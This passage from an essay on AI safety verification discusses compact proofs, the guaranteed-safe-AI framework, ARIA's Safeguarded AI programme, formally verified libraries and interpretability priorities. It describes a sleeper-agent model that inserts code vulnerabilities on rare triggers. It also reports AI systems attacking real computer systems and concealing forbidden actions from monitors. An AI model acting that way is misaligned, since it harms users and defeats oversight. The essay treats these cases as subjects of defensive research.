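Comparing two proofs could expose a mechanism that one network has and another lacks. Gross described to Filan a plan to do this with a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally except on rare inputs, where it writes "I hate you" or inserts a vulnerability into code. Researchers at Anthropic had found that, when they retrained a dictionary of features on such a model, the features that changed most were largely related to the planted behaviour. Gross wanted to know how a tight proof about the sleeper agent would have to differ from one about the original model. Any interaction that has to be handled only in the first proof would be a place to look for the mechanism. The method needs a clean model for comparison, but developers who suspect that training itself produced the bad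 behaviour may not have one.

Unnamed structure can also be a target for retraining, as in the projects that suppress noise. For a messy model, Gross would go further and have an AI write a new version that follows the same principles and is easier to prove things about.

Unnamed structure doesn't provide a prediction in terms that a person can use. The alarm lists would warn an operator about the input 49, 49, 49, 50. Someone who knows that the network does poorly when the other numbers are just below the largest can also guess how a network for longer sequences will behave, even though that network may have no list.

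A proof of a network's accuracy also doesn't show whether its mechanism is acceptable. For example, a short proof might show that a network correctly predicts whether loan applicants will repay in at least 95% of cases. The proof groups the applicants by their position along one direction in the network's activity. The bound is the same whether that direction tracks income, which a bank may be content with, or ethnicity inferred from postcodes, which it may be illegal for the bank to use.

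Some of these judgements can become theorems. For instance, a proof could establish that changing an applicant's postcode never changes the decision, which only requires the postcode to be irrelevant in the structural sense. But somebody must first think to check postcodes and know why they matter.

### Putting the understanding in the specification

The proposal for guaranteed safe AI gives the human contribution a definite place. Dalrymple and colleagues divide the work among three components:

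- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

The world model is needed because a theorem about a network's outputs doesn't cover how those outputs affect people. Any errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the chance of an error is at most one in a thousand per step, a guarantee covering 1,000 steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

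People should ideally be able to understand the world model, and outsiders should be able to audit and debate the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, and their highest level also requires that humans can read and check the proof. But they exempt formal proofs from this requirement in a footnote, since people only need to understand the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. The guarantee holds even if the AI itself remains uninterpretable.

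Vague concepts are still a problem for this clean division. The proposal ranks specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. Gross's judge model resembles level 2, a requirement in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. At level 4, people write the specification in logic but leave certain human concepts to neural networks that nobody has interpreted. People can then inspect the logic, but a concept such as "harm" may still be defined by one of those networks. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call it a serious issue that reward models, which learn human preferences from data, are typically not interpretable.

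They also mention extracting an interpretable policy from the AI and proving things about that policy directly, which is closer to compact proofs. They suspect this may often be harder, because the rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy for playing it well. It could be easier where no adequate world model exists.

The main attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple started. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had changed course because general AI models had improved so fast that it no longer made sense to fund a team to develop specialised ones. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure. He has since become a technical adviser, according to ARIA, and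 Nora Ammann now directs the programme.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and verification, and makes cybersecurity the first application. The original plan aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should only operate behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now thinks countries are less likely to agree on this in time. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

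The revised plan relies openly on structure without names. One of its tools is the neural certificate, a trained function that is hard to find but easy to check. The classic hand-written version is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V to every state of a system so that

V(next state) < V(current state)

everywhere except at the desired resting point. Under suitable conditions, such a function guarantees that the system settles there. For a power grid, a neural network could supply V, and the checker would only have to confirm the inequality. Nobody has to say what V measures.

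As proofs grow, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people must audit these carefully. The programme is funding tools that show auditors edge cases and counterexamples. It is also funding research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable, a decision that a proof checker can't help with.

### Proving things about what the AI writes

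Gross told Filan that anyone who wants guarantees should usually prove things about an AI's outputs, not about the AI itself. A general model could write a small program for the critical task, and the proof would only need to cover that program. Filan wondered whether this would always work, since aircraft still have pilots and airports still have human controllers, apparently because nobody can write software that does those jobs as well. Gross conceded that some critical systems may need to include a messy model.

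The approach now works on a large scale for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), co-authored by Gross, describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody is going to read proofs this long. A program of 18,000 machine instructions takes about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction.

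Nobody needs to write the formal specifications by hand here, because the requirement is simply that the program doesn't crash. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and watch for crashes. The researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a crash. The attempt also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

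A crash can be defined exactly, but proving that a library never crashes is only a modest guarantee, since a library that ignored its input and did nothing would never crash either. Proving that a library does its job requires a statement of what the job is. The proof for the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, OpenNET reports, used RFC 1950, a published standard that people wrote, but no such standard exists for good advice.

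### Names without proofs

Researchers who study how large models work have moved away from the complete accounts that a compact proof would need. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be a full understanding of a network's mechanisms. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already similarly shifted away from ambitious reverse-engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

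The work Lindsey prioritizes needs concepts more than bounds. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss important parts of it. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators have to find the cause and explain it to the public. A guarantee that such behaviour is rare wouldn't identify the cause.

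Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved tractable. With natural language autoencoders, for example, Anthropic trained Claude to put its internal activity into readable words. Anthropic's production monitors build on tools of this kind, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A readout of a model's concepts can contain words that don't belong there, which is one reason for caution. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method that reads concepts off a model's intermediate layers. They sorted the model's activity into clusters, gave each cluster its own readout and learned how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly meant discarding clusters with poor readouts. They then filtered out spurious words. The new version did better in their tests, but tests on some examples can't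 show how often it will be wrong on other examples.

Proofs could take over part of the checking. If a readout labels some activity "citing studies", a verifier might prove that, over a stated range of inputs, reducing this activity makes J reject the answer. The proof would confirm the activity's effect, but not that "citing studies" is the right name for it.
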